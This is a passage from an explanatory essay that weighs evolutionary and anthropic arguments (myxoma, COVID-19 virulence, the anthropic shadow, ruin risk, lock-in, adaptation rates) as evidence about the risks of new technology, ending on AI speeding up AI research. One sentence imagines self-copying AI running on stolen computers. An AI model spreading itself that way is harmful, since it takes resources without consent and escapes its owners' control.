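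These experiments show convincingly that vaccination can keep strains in circulation that would otherwise kill too fast to spread, but as Read and colleagues say, they don't show that vaccination produced those strains. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* dates the first rise in virulence to the early 1960s, when farmers began to keep large flocks in crowded sheds. Farmers have also halved the lifespan of broilers, so a virus that kills its host loses less time in which it could have spread.

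The result is not a reason to avoid vaccines in general. Marek's vaccines greatly reduced farmers' losses despite the virus's evolution, and most human vaccines do block transmission. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, point out that the theory behind the experiments relies heavily on one form of the trade-off, in which the host's death limits transmission. A vaccine that doesn't block transmission may even help unvaccinated neighbours. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* found that vaccinated birds can pass on less virus and so cause milder disease in the birds they infect.

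### SARS-CoV-2

COVID-19 at first became more lethal as the virus evolved, although many people during the pandemic expected it to turn into another common cold. By the estimates that Kun and colleagues collect, the Alpha variant, which spread through Europe in early 2021, was 50 to 100 per cent more transmissible than the strain it replaced and about 50 per cent more lethal. Delta spread faster still and may have been as lethal as Alpha. Omicron, which took over in 2022, spread fastest of the three and carried a lower risk of death.

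Omicron came from a separate branch of the virus's family tree, not from Delta, so its lower severity was not the end of the gradual decline that the law of declining virulence predicts. One group of researchers called that lower severity "nothing but a lucky coincidence". Omicron was still dangerous to people without immunity. In early 2022 it killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong, where many of the oldest residents were unvaccinated. Much of the later fall in deaths elsewhere was due to immunity, which is a change in the hosts rather than the virus.

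The trade-off model gives a reason not to have expected COVID-19 to become less deadly. People with the disease are often infectious before they have symptoms, and those who die usually do so one or two weeks after symptoms begin, when they may no longer be shedding live virus. A higher death rate therefore hardly shortens the infectious period. This means $a$ has almost no effect on the denominator of the formula, so selection does little to reduce $a$. The virus also evolves to escape immunity and can infect mink, deer and cats, which the simple model doesn't allow for. Kun and colleagues conclude that the virus's lethality "will decrease, increase, or stay the same".

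### When the precedents hold

Selection makes a disease milder if the disease starts out deadlier than the level at which it spreads best, if the host's death cuts transmission short, and if milder strains spread well enough to benefit from the host's longer survival. Myxoma met all three conditions in 1950, and with a death rate of 99.8 per cent, it could hardly have become deadlier. Other diseases have not all become milder. Kun and colleagues report that HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland, and became more virulent in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, and selection doesn't make it milder in people because they almost never pass it on.

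Boudry's claim that parasites almost never kill off their host populations is stronger, but the main explanation is that epidemics fade as hosts become scarce, not that parasites become mild. In the formula, $R_0$ is proportional to $N$, so if a parasite has an $R_0$ of 5, each infection causes fewer than one new infection once more than four fifths of the hosts are gone. This protection fails if the parasite can live on another species while it kills off the first. A chytrid fungus that infects hundreds of amphibian species has helped to drive several frog species extinct. A population can also survive an epidemic but be severely reduced, as when myxoma killed about 99 per cent of Britain's wild rabbits.

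The comparison with parasites is therefore reassuring about self-copying AI only if harming people would make the AI copy itself less. A program that needed willing users might evolve to treat them well, but one that could run on stolen computers would be more like rabies, since it could spread without the people it harmed.

The arms race between the rabbits and the virus fits Boudry's third precedent, since neither side has won. By the early 1990s, after 40 years, Australia's farming regions had perhaps 5 per cent of their former number of rabbits and its dry rangelands perhaps 25 per cent. Resistance had spread because the rabbits without it died. At Lake Urana the death rate took seven generations to fall to 26 per cent, which in humans would be nearly 200 years.

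## What a long record of survival shows about new dangers

Australia's rabbits survived the myxoma virus, and the record of survival goes back much further. Life on Earth has survived nearly 4 billion years of asteroid impacts, eruptions and ice ages, and humanity has survived at least 200,000 years of them. An optimist might naturally conclude that both are hard to destroy and will survive the next danger too.

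More than 99 per cent of all species that ever existed are extinct, according to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). The record of survival is also biased, because nobody would be here to observe it if life on Earth had ended.

### Who is there to see the record

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only survivors are there to observe it. Bostrom imagines that life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before any observers evolved. Observers on the remaining 0.1 per cent would all look back on an unbroken record of survival. They would see the same record if life nearly always flourished, so Bostrom concludes that it does not support the belief that life's prospects are generally good.

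The earth scientist Toby Tyrrell quantified a similar idea in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*. He gave 100,000 planets random climate feedbacks and simulated each planet 100 times, for 3 billion years per run. According to the University of Southampton (2020), about 8,700 planets stayed habitable at least once. About 8,000 of these stayed habitable in fewer than 50 of their 100 runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than ten. According to the science magazine Eos, a planet that stayed habitable in one run had only a 39 per cent chance of doing so in the next.

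These figures imply that fewer than 3 per cent of all runs succeeded, so one success should raise anyone's estimate of a planet's chances more than tenfold. Even so, the planet would probably fail if it started again. Its inhabitants could fairly infer that their climate was unusually stable, but not that their existence had been a safe bet. (Tyrrell drew the feedbacks at random, and real planets may be more or less stable than his.)

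With enough planets, observers will almost certainly exist somewhere, even if the odds on each planet are low. If life starts on 10,000 planets and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing observers, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99 per cent. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the odds on each planet from the existence of observers somewhere.

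Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two rival rules for reasoning from the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories that make their own existence more likely, which supports the optimist. But it also strongly favours any theory that fills the universe with people, which many philosophers find absurd. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who exist. All of those observers live on planets where life survived, so Bostrom's conclusion follows. Brewer and colleagues propose a third method, and judge that life could still be very rare even though it started early on Earth.

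Philosophers haven't settled what a long record of survival shows about new dangers. This leaves in doubt the optimistic argument's premise that selection rather than luck produced the good record, because the record alone can't establish that selection was responsible.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the same bias distorts estimates of particular dangers. Suppose that a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given million years, and that humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 500 have an eruption, and humans survive in 50 of those. They also survive in the 500 histories without one. Survivors therefore find an eruption in 50 of 550 histories, or one in 11, although the true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

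In general, if $P$ is the chance of the event and $Q$ the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the one that survivors see by a factor of

$$\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}.$$

The factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories nobody could observe. The bias matters most for hazards such as supervolcanoes, which scientists know mainly from traces on Earth. It matters less for exploding stars, because astronomers can count those in other galaxies.

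The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts the arithmetic but thinks it is applied to the wrong question. We could use the factor of 5.5 to predict the record if we already knew the true chance. But we know the record and want to estimate the chance, and for that purpose our survival is itself evidence.

Suppose that a world's risk of destruction is either 50 or 10 per cent per century, with even odds. Of 1,000 such worlds, 500 face the higher risk and 500 the lower, and 250 of the first group and 450 of the second survive the first century. A survivor should therefore lower the probability of living in a higher-risk world from 50 per cent to 250/700, or 36 per cent. Thomas imagines a Martian watching Earth from a safe distance. She has the same evidence about the danger as the people on Earth, so she should reach the same figure, even though she could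 have observed Earth's destruction and they couldn't.

Much of the appeal of the anthropic shadow comes from an analogy with fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches only big fish, so the catch is no evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the big holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. Survival resembles the second net, because whether a late generation exists depends on how dangerous the world is.

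For events that might or might not kill everyone, Thomas finds that two effects cancel, so the best estimate is close to the observed frequency. Long survival suggests that such events are rare, but only survivors can examine the record, which suggests that the events are more common than it shows. If the event has never happened, an estimate of zero is probably too low, but the same is true when estimating the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times.

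Will Howard challenged this in the discussion under Eli Rose's 2024 forum post about the paper. He described a game in which drawing a red ball eliminates the player. Anyone still playing has seen no red balls, so Howard expected ordinary updating to make survivors reckless. He then simulated the game and withdrew the objection. Survivors come disproportionately from games with few red balls, and ordinary updating already accounts for this.

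In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that a shadow can return if there are many planets and people compare themselves only with observers who live equally late in their own planet's history. He thought this was a strange group to choose. The choice is arguably less strange for estimates about the billions of years when Earth had no observers, so the shadow may still affect those estimates.

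I think Thomas is right about dangers that have threatened humans throughout their history. Survival is evidence that those dangers are small, though it doesn't show that life elsewhere usually survives or that its success on Earth was inevitable. Neither side gives much reason to feel safe from new dangers. Thomas begins by noting that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

### A bound on natural extinction

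Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's age to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly extinction rate $\mu$ is constant, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. With a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

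A species may need a very long time to learn to date fossils, in which case every species that does this calculation will find a long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this selection effect by modelling several ways the ability might arise. When it arises by chance at a constant rate, their upper limit on the extinction rate never rises by more than a factor of two, however slowly the ability tends to arise. This is because if species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that learned to date fossils would have learned unusually fast, and they would see a short record.

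The bias becomes severe only if the ability takes an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because human groups developed at different speeds. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas reaches the same limits more directly. Humans had to survive for however long they needed to become scientists, so those years count as evidence.

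The limits also agree with other data. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. By one estimate, supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest limit, but most such eruptions evidently don't kill everyone. People in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, 74,000 years ago.

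None of this applies to causes of extinction that our ancestors didn't face. The calculation assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen, but nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 of the 200,000 years. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the loosest limit on the risk from nature. Kennedy was guessing, and the one in 1,000 is only an illustration, but humanity's survival before nuclear weapons can't show that either number is too high.

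A long record of survival can be evidence about a new technology if the same conditions have already occurred in nature. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything. They found the risk negligible because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years with more energy than any collider could reach. Ćirković and colleagues objected that survivors would see an intact Earth however dangerous the collisions were.

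Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this objection by using the date at which Earth formed. Frequent vacuum decay would also stop new planets from forming, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed fairly late, they derived a limit of one such catastrophe per billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the method fails for any catastrophe that destroys planets but doesn't stop new ones from forming. Thomas thinks the formation date is unnecessary, since survival alone gives a slightly tighter limit.

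Nature has not run this kind of trial for nuclear arsenals or advanced AI, so their safety record begins with their invention.

### Eighty clean years

If the chance of ruin is $p$ each year and doesn't change, the chance that ruin comes within $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Ruin here means a loss from which no recovery is possible.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Within 10 years | Within 80 years | Within 500 years |
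|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 55% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

The world has gone slightly more than 80 years without a nuclear war since 1945. Even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year throughout, the chance of getting through 80 years safely would have been about 45 per cent, because $0.99^{80}\approx 0.45$. The record therefore doesn't prove that deterrence works, though people often take it as proof.

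A record of 80 years without a catastrophe is still some evidence that the risk is low. Such a record has a 92 per cent chance of occurring if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, about twice its chance if the risk is 1 per cent. Someone who started with even odds between the two should now put 67 per cent on the lower one. The record is much stronger evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, which would produce it less than 2 per cent of the time. Evidence that strong against a risk of 1 per cent would take about 400 years without a catastrophe.

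Near misses are more informative than survival alone. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Researchers can count such incidents and estimate how often one would lead to war. That estimate is mostly guesswork, and near misses don't show how many people a war would kill.

*The Precautionary Principle*, by Taleb and others, argues that small risks of ruin are never acceptable. Someone who takes a tiny risk once and survives has just as good a reason to take it again, and after enough repetitions ruin is practically certain. The paper concludes that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

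A civilisation can survive a dangerous period if it reduces the danger quickly enough. A constant yearly risk of ruin makes ruin all but certain in the long run, but suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and then shrinks each year by 2 per cent of its current value. The chance that ruin ever comes is then about 39 per cent, even over an infinite future.

### Many local trials or one global trial

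Trial and error works only if somebody survives the errors. Imagine 1,000 isolated islands that all adopt a new technology, which has a 1 per cent chance per decade of destroying each island that uses it. After ten years about ten islands are gone, and the others can find out what happened and give up the technology.

If the islands are instead connected, so that the technology destroys either all of them or none, the expected number of deaths in the first decade is the same. But there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing happens in that decade, so nobody learns about the danger and the apparent success encourages everyone to continue. After 80 decades the connected islands have probably been destroyed, while the isolated ones stopped using the technology after losing 1 per cent of their number.

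Natural selection has mostly worked as it does on isolated islands, where one population can die out while others survive. Engineers also often learn from local failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and later aircraft were safer. Taleb and his co-authors write that "local failure serves as information for improvement" and that global failure does not. Because there is only one Earth, a global failure would also leave selection with no survivors to choose from.

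But their contrast between nature and engineering is too neat. When microbes evolved photosynthesis, the oxygen they released spread around the world and caused a mass extinction, according to *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* reports Tyrrell's broader argument that when evolutionary innovations changed Earth's chemistry and climate, they hindered life at least as often as they helped it. These cases weaken the claim that nature reliably limits risk, but they support the worry about anything that spreads everywhere.

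Taleb and his co-authors also rely on survival when they argue that everyday natural variations must be safe because Earth has been through trillions of them. If the anthropic shadow were real, it would undermine this argument. On Thomas's view, the argument is sound, at least for variations as small and frequent as those of the past.

People can have time to learn from a technology's harms even when it is used worldwide. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production. The damage was worldwide, but it was slow, measurable and largely reversible. If a harm appeared only after a technology was everywhere, and then acted fast, small tests would not reveal it beforehand and people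 would have no time to learn from it afterward.

### Whether ruin has an infinite cost

Taleb and his co-authors measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Since ruin lasts forever, they treat its harm as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad would forbid almost everything. A vaccine laboratory might leak a new pathogen, and an ordinary flight might carry the first case of a deadly pandemic. Doing nothing also carries a chance of ruin, because without vaccine research or asteroid tracking, humanity might be destroyed by a pandemic or an impact it could have prevented. If every option has infinite expected harm, comparing expected harms can't show that a risk of one in a trillion is better than a risk of 1 per cent.

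Taleb and his co-authors answer that their rule covers only harms that could spread through the whole system. Crossing the road is dangerous, but one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. They regard some other risks as having "practically" zero probability. This is sensible, but any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, still gives an infinite expected harm. They therefore need a threshold below which a risk doesn't count, and such a threshold would work without assuming that any harm is infinite.

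A defender could drop the multiplication and tell policy makers to minimise the chance of ruin first and consider other benefits only to break ties. That rule can at least rank the options. But following it would mean giving up any benefit, such as a cure for cancer, to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion.

If the costs are finite, we can again calculate the expected loss, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines as the probability of an event times the average loss if it happens. The paper stresses that somebody has to choose explicitly how to value humanity's future. One way to keep that value finite is to account for other dangers that could end the future anyway. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, treats extinction risk as one reason people give less weight to later years.

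If the background risk is constant at $r$ a year, humanity can expect about $1/r$ more years. With $r$ at 1 in 870,000, a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of ruin shortens that expected future by less than a year, and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance shortens it by 8,700 years. Few benefits could justify the larger risk, but many could justify the smaller one. Weighing risks this way keeps most of what Taleb and his co-authors want without banning vaccine laboratories.

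By the same calculation, if the background risk is 1 per cent a year, humanity can expect only 100 more years, and the 1 per cent gamble shortens that by just one year. The more dangers people already accept, the less serious each further danger looks. This is the paradox that gives *The Paradox of Doom* its title. People who weigh such gambles one at a time could accept all of them, when they would do far better to reduce the dangers together.

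## How technological change differs from biological evolution

The record of natural selection is evidence about technology only if selection works on inventions much as it does on organisms. Many people assume that it does, because inventions also vary and compete, and people copy the successful ones. Perry Metzger, for instance, wrote that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky replied that the amount of pressure matters, because a little is enough to remove incompetent companies, but it takes a great deal to build something like an eye.

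### Conditions for cumulative selection

Cumulative selection is selection repeated over many generations with faithful inheritance, so that adaptations build on one another. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage. A single new copy has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, and if it does, the spread takes 768 generations. (A standard approximation, $2\ln(N)/s$, gives this figure for a population $N$ of 100,000 and an advantage $s$ of 0.03.) A second gene that helps only in combination with the first can't spread reliably until the first is common, so an organ with many parts takes a very long time to evolve.

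The first gene also has to survive until the second arrives. DNA picks up about one copying error per 100 million bases in each generation, so the chance that a given base stays unchanged for 768 generations is above 99.999 per cent. Less accurate copying could cancel the 3 per cent advantage. If a share $u$ of the carriers' offspring fail to inherit the trait, it spreads only when $1.03(1-u)$ is greater than 1, so $u$ must be below about 2.9 per cent. If one copy in ten fails, a trait needs an advantage of more than 11 per cent to avoid disappearing.

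Lewontin's three conditions are therefore enough for some change but not for complex adaptations, for which Yudkowsky lists seven conditions. The table applies these seven to companies and to self-copying nanodevices, hypothetical machines that would assemble copies of themselves atom by atom.

| Condition | Companies | Nanodevices with encrypted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Occasionally, through spin-offs | Yes |
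| Their characteristics vary substantially | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | They differ more in survival | Hardly at all |
| The same characteristics keep leading to more reproduction | Only while markets stay similar | Too little variation to matter |
| Inheritance is accurate over many generations | No | Yes |
| New members often make up a large part of the population | In some industries | Only until material runs out |
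| All this continues for many generations | No | No |

Companies don't evolve as organisms do, mainly because they don't reliably pass on their traits. A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, and a new company can't copy its parent's chief executive. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate improvements over more than about four generations. Yudkowsky adds that even with perfect copying, companies would so far have had ten generations at most. Bankruptcy does select which companies survive, but the survivors, like long-lived stars, don't pass their strengths on to new ones.

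Yudkowsky also compares how much information selection and design contribute. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. If half of all companies go bankrupt, survival gives one bit about which ones work, and if only one in 1,000 survives, it gives about ten. A complex product needs hundreds or thousands of bits, and nearly all of them come from people thinking. A reliable aircraft is therefore good evidence of careful engineering and testing, but little evidence of how powerful selection among aircraft manufacturers is.

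Some readers of the post objected that companies don't need to reproduce, because they copy business methods, documents and software from one another. One suggested that the unit of selection is the business plan, an idea from Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*. Another doubted that people copy business plans accurately enough. The objection is right about some practices, such as double-entry bookkeeping, which firms have copied from one another since the Middle Ages without changing its basic rules. But people designed double-entry bookkeeping and saw why it was useful, so its success doesn't show what selection could do on its own.

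Nanodevices could copy their instructions accurately for thousands of generations, so engineers would have to prevent them from evolving. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed encrypting the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A copying error would then produce a device that doesn't work instead of one that works slightly differently. Errors in assembly might still pass from one device to the next. Yudkowsky imagines an error that lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. If one device in a million had this advantage, its descendants would need about 63,000 years to make up half the population. The devices would run out of material long before then. If each weighed a trillionth of a gram, they would weigh as much as the Earth after 132 doublings, or about 37 hours.

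### One round of selection can be enough

A reply under the post pointed out that selection can cause disaster without producing anything complex. Suppose nanodevices copy themselves until a separate circuit switches the copying off. A mutation that breaks this circuit produces a device whose descendants never stop copying themselves, and they soon outnumber all the others. If a device doubles every 1,000 seconds, it will have about a billion descendants after 30 doublings, or a little over eight hours. If each new copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of a broken circuit, the chance that at least one of those descendants is a runaway is about two thirds.

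Cancer starts in a similar way, when cells lose genes that restrain their growth and then outgrow their neighbours. Encryption would protect against this only if it also covered the circuit that stops the copying. Another reader doubted that designers would accept encryption, since a device that has to keep decrypting its instructions would be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

Yudkowsky's list is about complex adaptations, so the reply doesn't refute it. But the reply further weakens the case for optimism, because selection needs all seven conditions to build a reliable safeguard and can remove a safeguard with a single mutation and a few hours of growth.

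### How inventions vary and spread

Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, while inventors try things they have some reason to expect will work. Inventors can also make leaps that selection can't. No series of small changes, each an improvement on the last, leads from a piston engine to a jet engine. But inventors improve only what they pay attention to. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, but burning the petrol released lead into the air. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Midgley later helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. They also damaged the ozone layer, which he had no reason to check for.

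Ideas also cross from one kind of technology to another. Bacteria often exchange genes, but animals get nearly all of theirs from their parents. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles for a living, drove their aeroplane's propellers with chains and sprockets like those on a bicycle. Such borrowing is one reason technology improves so much faster than animals do.

When people borrow ideas from one another, an idea's success depends less on the success of the people who use it. A parasite that passes only from mother to offspring depends on the mother's survival, while one that spreads between unrelated hosts can kill them and still survive. Similarly, a business practice can spread from firm to firm faster than it ruins them. Before 2008, banks copied one another's profitable trade in securities based on risky mortgages, and the losses came after most large banks had joined in.

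Natural selection keeps a useful feature whether or not anyone understands it, but engineers who redesign a technology can easily throw such a feature away. A computer can copy a program perfectly, but the engineers who revise it may not know why it worked. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, around 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, few records remained and most of the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material had faults. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity that the original process had left in and modern cleaning removed. The material's original makers hadn't known that it needed the impurity either.

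Unlike mutations, new products can also reach the whole world almost at once, with no local trials first. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world without trying it on a small group of them first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had received it and crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Technicians could repair the computers by hand, so services recovered within days.

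### Lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard

Early choices of technology can be hard to reverse, a problem economists call lock-in. Suppose that a new user gets a value of 10 from technology A and 12 from technology B, plus 1 for every other person who already uses the same one. If five people use A and nobody uses B, the new user gets 15 from A and only 12 from B. The new user chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next person. Everyone would be better off if they all switched to B together, but nobody gains by switching alone.

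The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it won because of its early lead, and that the market remained stuck with it even after a better layout appeared. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, and employers bought the machines that most typists could use. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

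The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that QWERTY may not be worse than Dvorak's keyboard. They argued that the Navy had treated the two groups of typists differently and that Dvorak, a naval officer at the time, had probably been involved in its tests. They preferred Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US government, in which typists needed more than 100 hours of practice on Dvorak's keyboard to get back to their old speed. With further training, typists who had stayed with QWERTY improved more than those who had switched. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias in turn. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten many competing keyboards in its early decades, some of them in public typing contests.

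If the Dvorak layout is 4 per cent faster and takes 100 hours to learn, someone who types for 200 hours a year saves eight hours a year and needs more than 12 years to make up the time spent learning. A full-time typist who types for 1,500 hours a year would need less than two. QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that markets get stuck with much worse products. But both sides accept that switching is difficult, and it would be just as difficult if the established product turned out to be dangerous.

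Evolution can also get stuck with a flawed design. In the eyes of humans and all other vertebrates, nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it. Octopuses evolved eyes separately, with the fibres behind the retina and no blind spot. Both designs could persist because they belonged to different lineages, but a worldwide technical standard may leave no alternative in use.

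### How fast a population can adapt

Selection also works at a limited speed. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande, and later Reinhard Bürger and Lynch, calculated how fast an environment can change before a population can no longer keep up. Suppose that as the climate warms, the best date for a bird to lay its eggs shifts by $k$ standard deviations per generation. A standard deviation measures how much the birds' laying dates typically differ from the average. Let $L$ be the distance between the average date and the best date. In a simple version of the model, selection moves the average by $h^2\gamma L$ per generation, where $h^2$ is the heritable share of the variation and $\gamma$ is the strength of selection. As in Grafen's model, the gap settles at the size where this movement equals $k$.

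The gap also slows the population's growth. If $r$ is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population, the actual rate is $r-\gamma L^2/2$. It reaches zero when $L=\sqrt{2r/\gamma}$, so the fastest change that the population can survive is

$$k_c = h^2\sqrt{2r\gamma}.$$

Suppose $h^2$ is 0.3, $\gamma$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.1, or about 10 per cent growth per generation. The population can then withstand a gap of up to two standard deviations without shrinking. Selection closes 1.5 per cent of the gap in each generation, so the population can persist only if the best date shifts by no more than 0.03 standard deviations per generation. If the date shifts by 0.04 instead, the gap widens, but the population still grows for about 90 generations before it starts to shrink. The birds would lay earlier and earlier during those generations, and an observer might conclude that they were adapting successfully.

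*Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* describes a later extension of the model that adds generation time and plasticity, which is an individual animal's ability to adjust to its surroundings without genetic change. The limit applies per generation, so a species that takes longer to breed can only keep up with slower change from year to year.

Bürger and Lynch estimated that populations can typically sustain change of no more than about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, and possibly as little as 0.01. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* calls the higher figure a ballpark estimate and describes a dispute about whether natural populations often change that fast. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) simulated 120,000 populations, basing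 most of their characteristics on studies of wild populations. Half died out within 141 generations, and only 5 per cent kept up with the changing environment for the full 240,000 generations. The researchers estimate that most species can sustain no more than 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation. They consider species with generation times above about four years especially vulnerable to climate change. At 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation, humans would need roughly 700 to 1,400 years to change by one standard deviation.

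Selection can go faster in a laboratory. Pagel and colleagues cite fruit flies that changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for at least 75 generations. But researchers in such experiments typically remove 80 to 95 per cent of each generation and then restore the population to its original size. A wild population that lost so many members every generation would probably die out.

### Surviving a sudden change

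A sudden change can threaten a population that would have survived a gradual one. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) defines evolutionary rescue as adaptation that is fast enough to save a population threatened with extinction. The population's size follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the original type dies and rising as a better-adapted type multiplies.

In 2009, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez put yeast populations of different sizes into a medium salty enough to kill the original strain. Small populations usually died out, while large ones often recovered because they were more likely to contain a resistant mutant. In further experiments, published in 2011, populations were more likely to survive a lethal dose if the salt had increased gradually beforehand. The review *Evolutionary rescue* also lists initial population size among the main factors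 that determine whether a population survives.

If each cell has a small chance $q$ of founding a resistant line, a population of $N$ cells survives with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

An experiment with bacteria and the antibiotic streptomycin fits this formula fairly well. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, 3 of 47 small populations survived, compared with 25 of 48 populations with 7.5 times the volume. The formula predicts from the small populations' survival rate that 39 per cent of the large ones would survive, and 52 per cent did.

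*Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) reports that new mutations can rescue a population only in a narrow range of conditions. If the stress is mild, the population survives without evolving, and if it is severe, the population dies before a helpful mutation can spread. Within that range, survival depends on a large, varied population in which only one individual needs to have the right mutation. A world with one set of rules for a new technology lacks this protection, because no alternative is in place if those rules are wrong.

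### The pace of AI

Genes play almost no part in how people adapt to new technology. A human generation lasts more than 25 years, and ChatGPT is only four years old. People adapt through learning, testing and law, which are closer to plasticity than to selection. These methods are much faster than genetic change but can still fall behind the technology.

Some AI systems now help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much this speeds up progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data from the AI company Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for more than 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified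 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the reasoning, but they can be fairly confident that progress sped up, because even the low end of METR's range, about 1.3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), is an acceleration.

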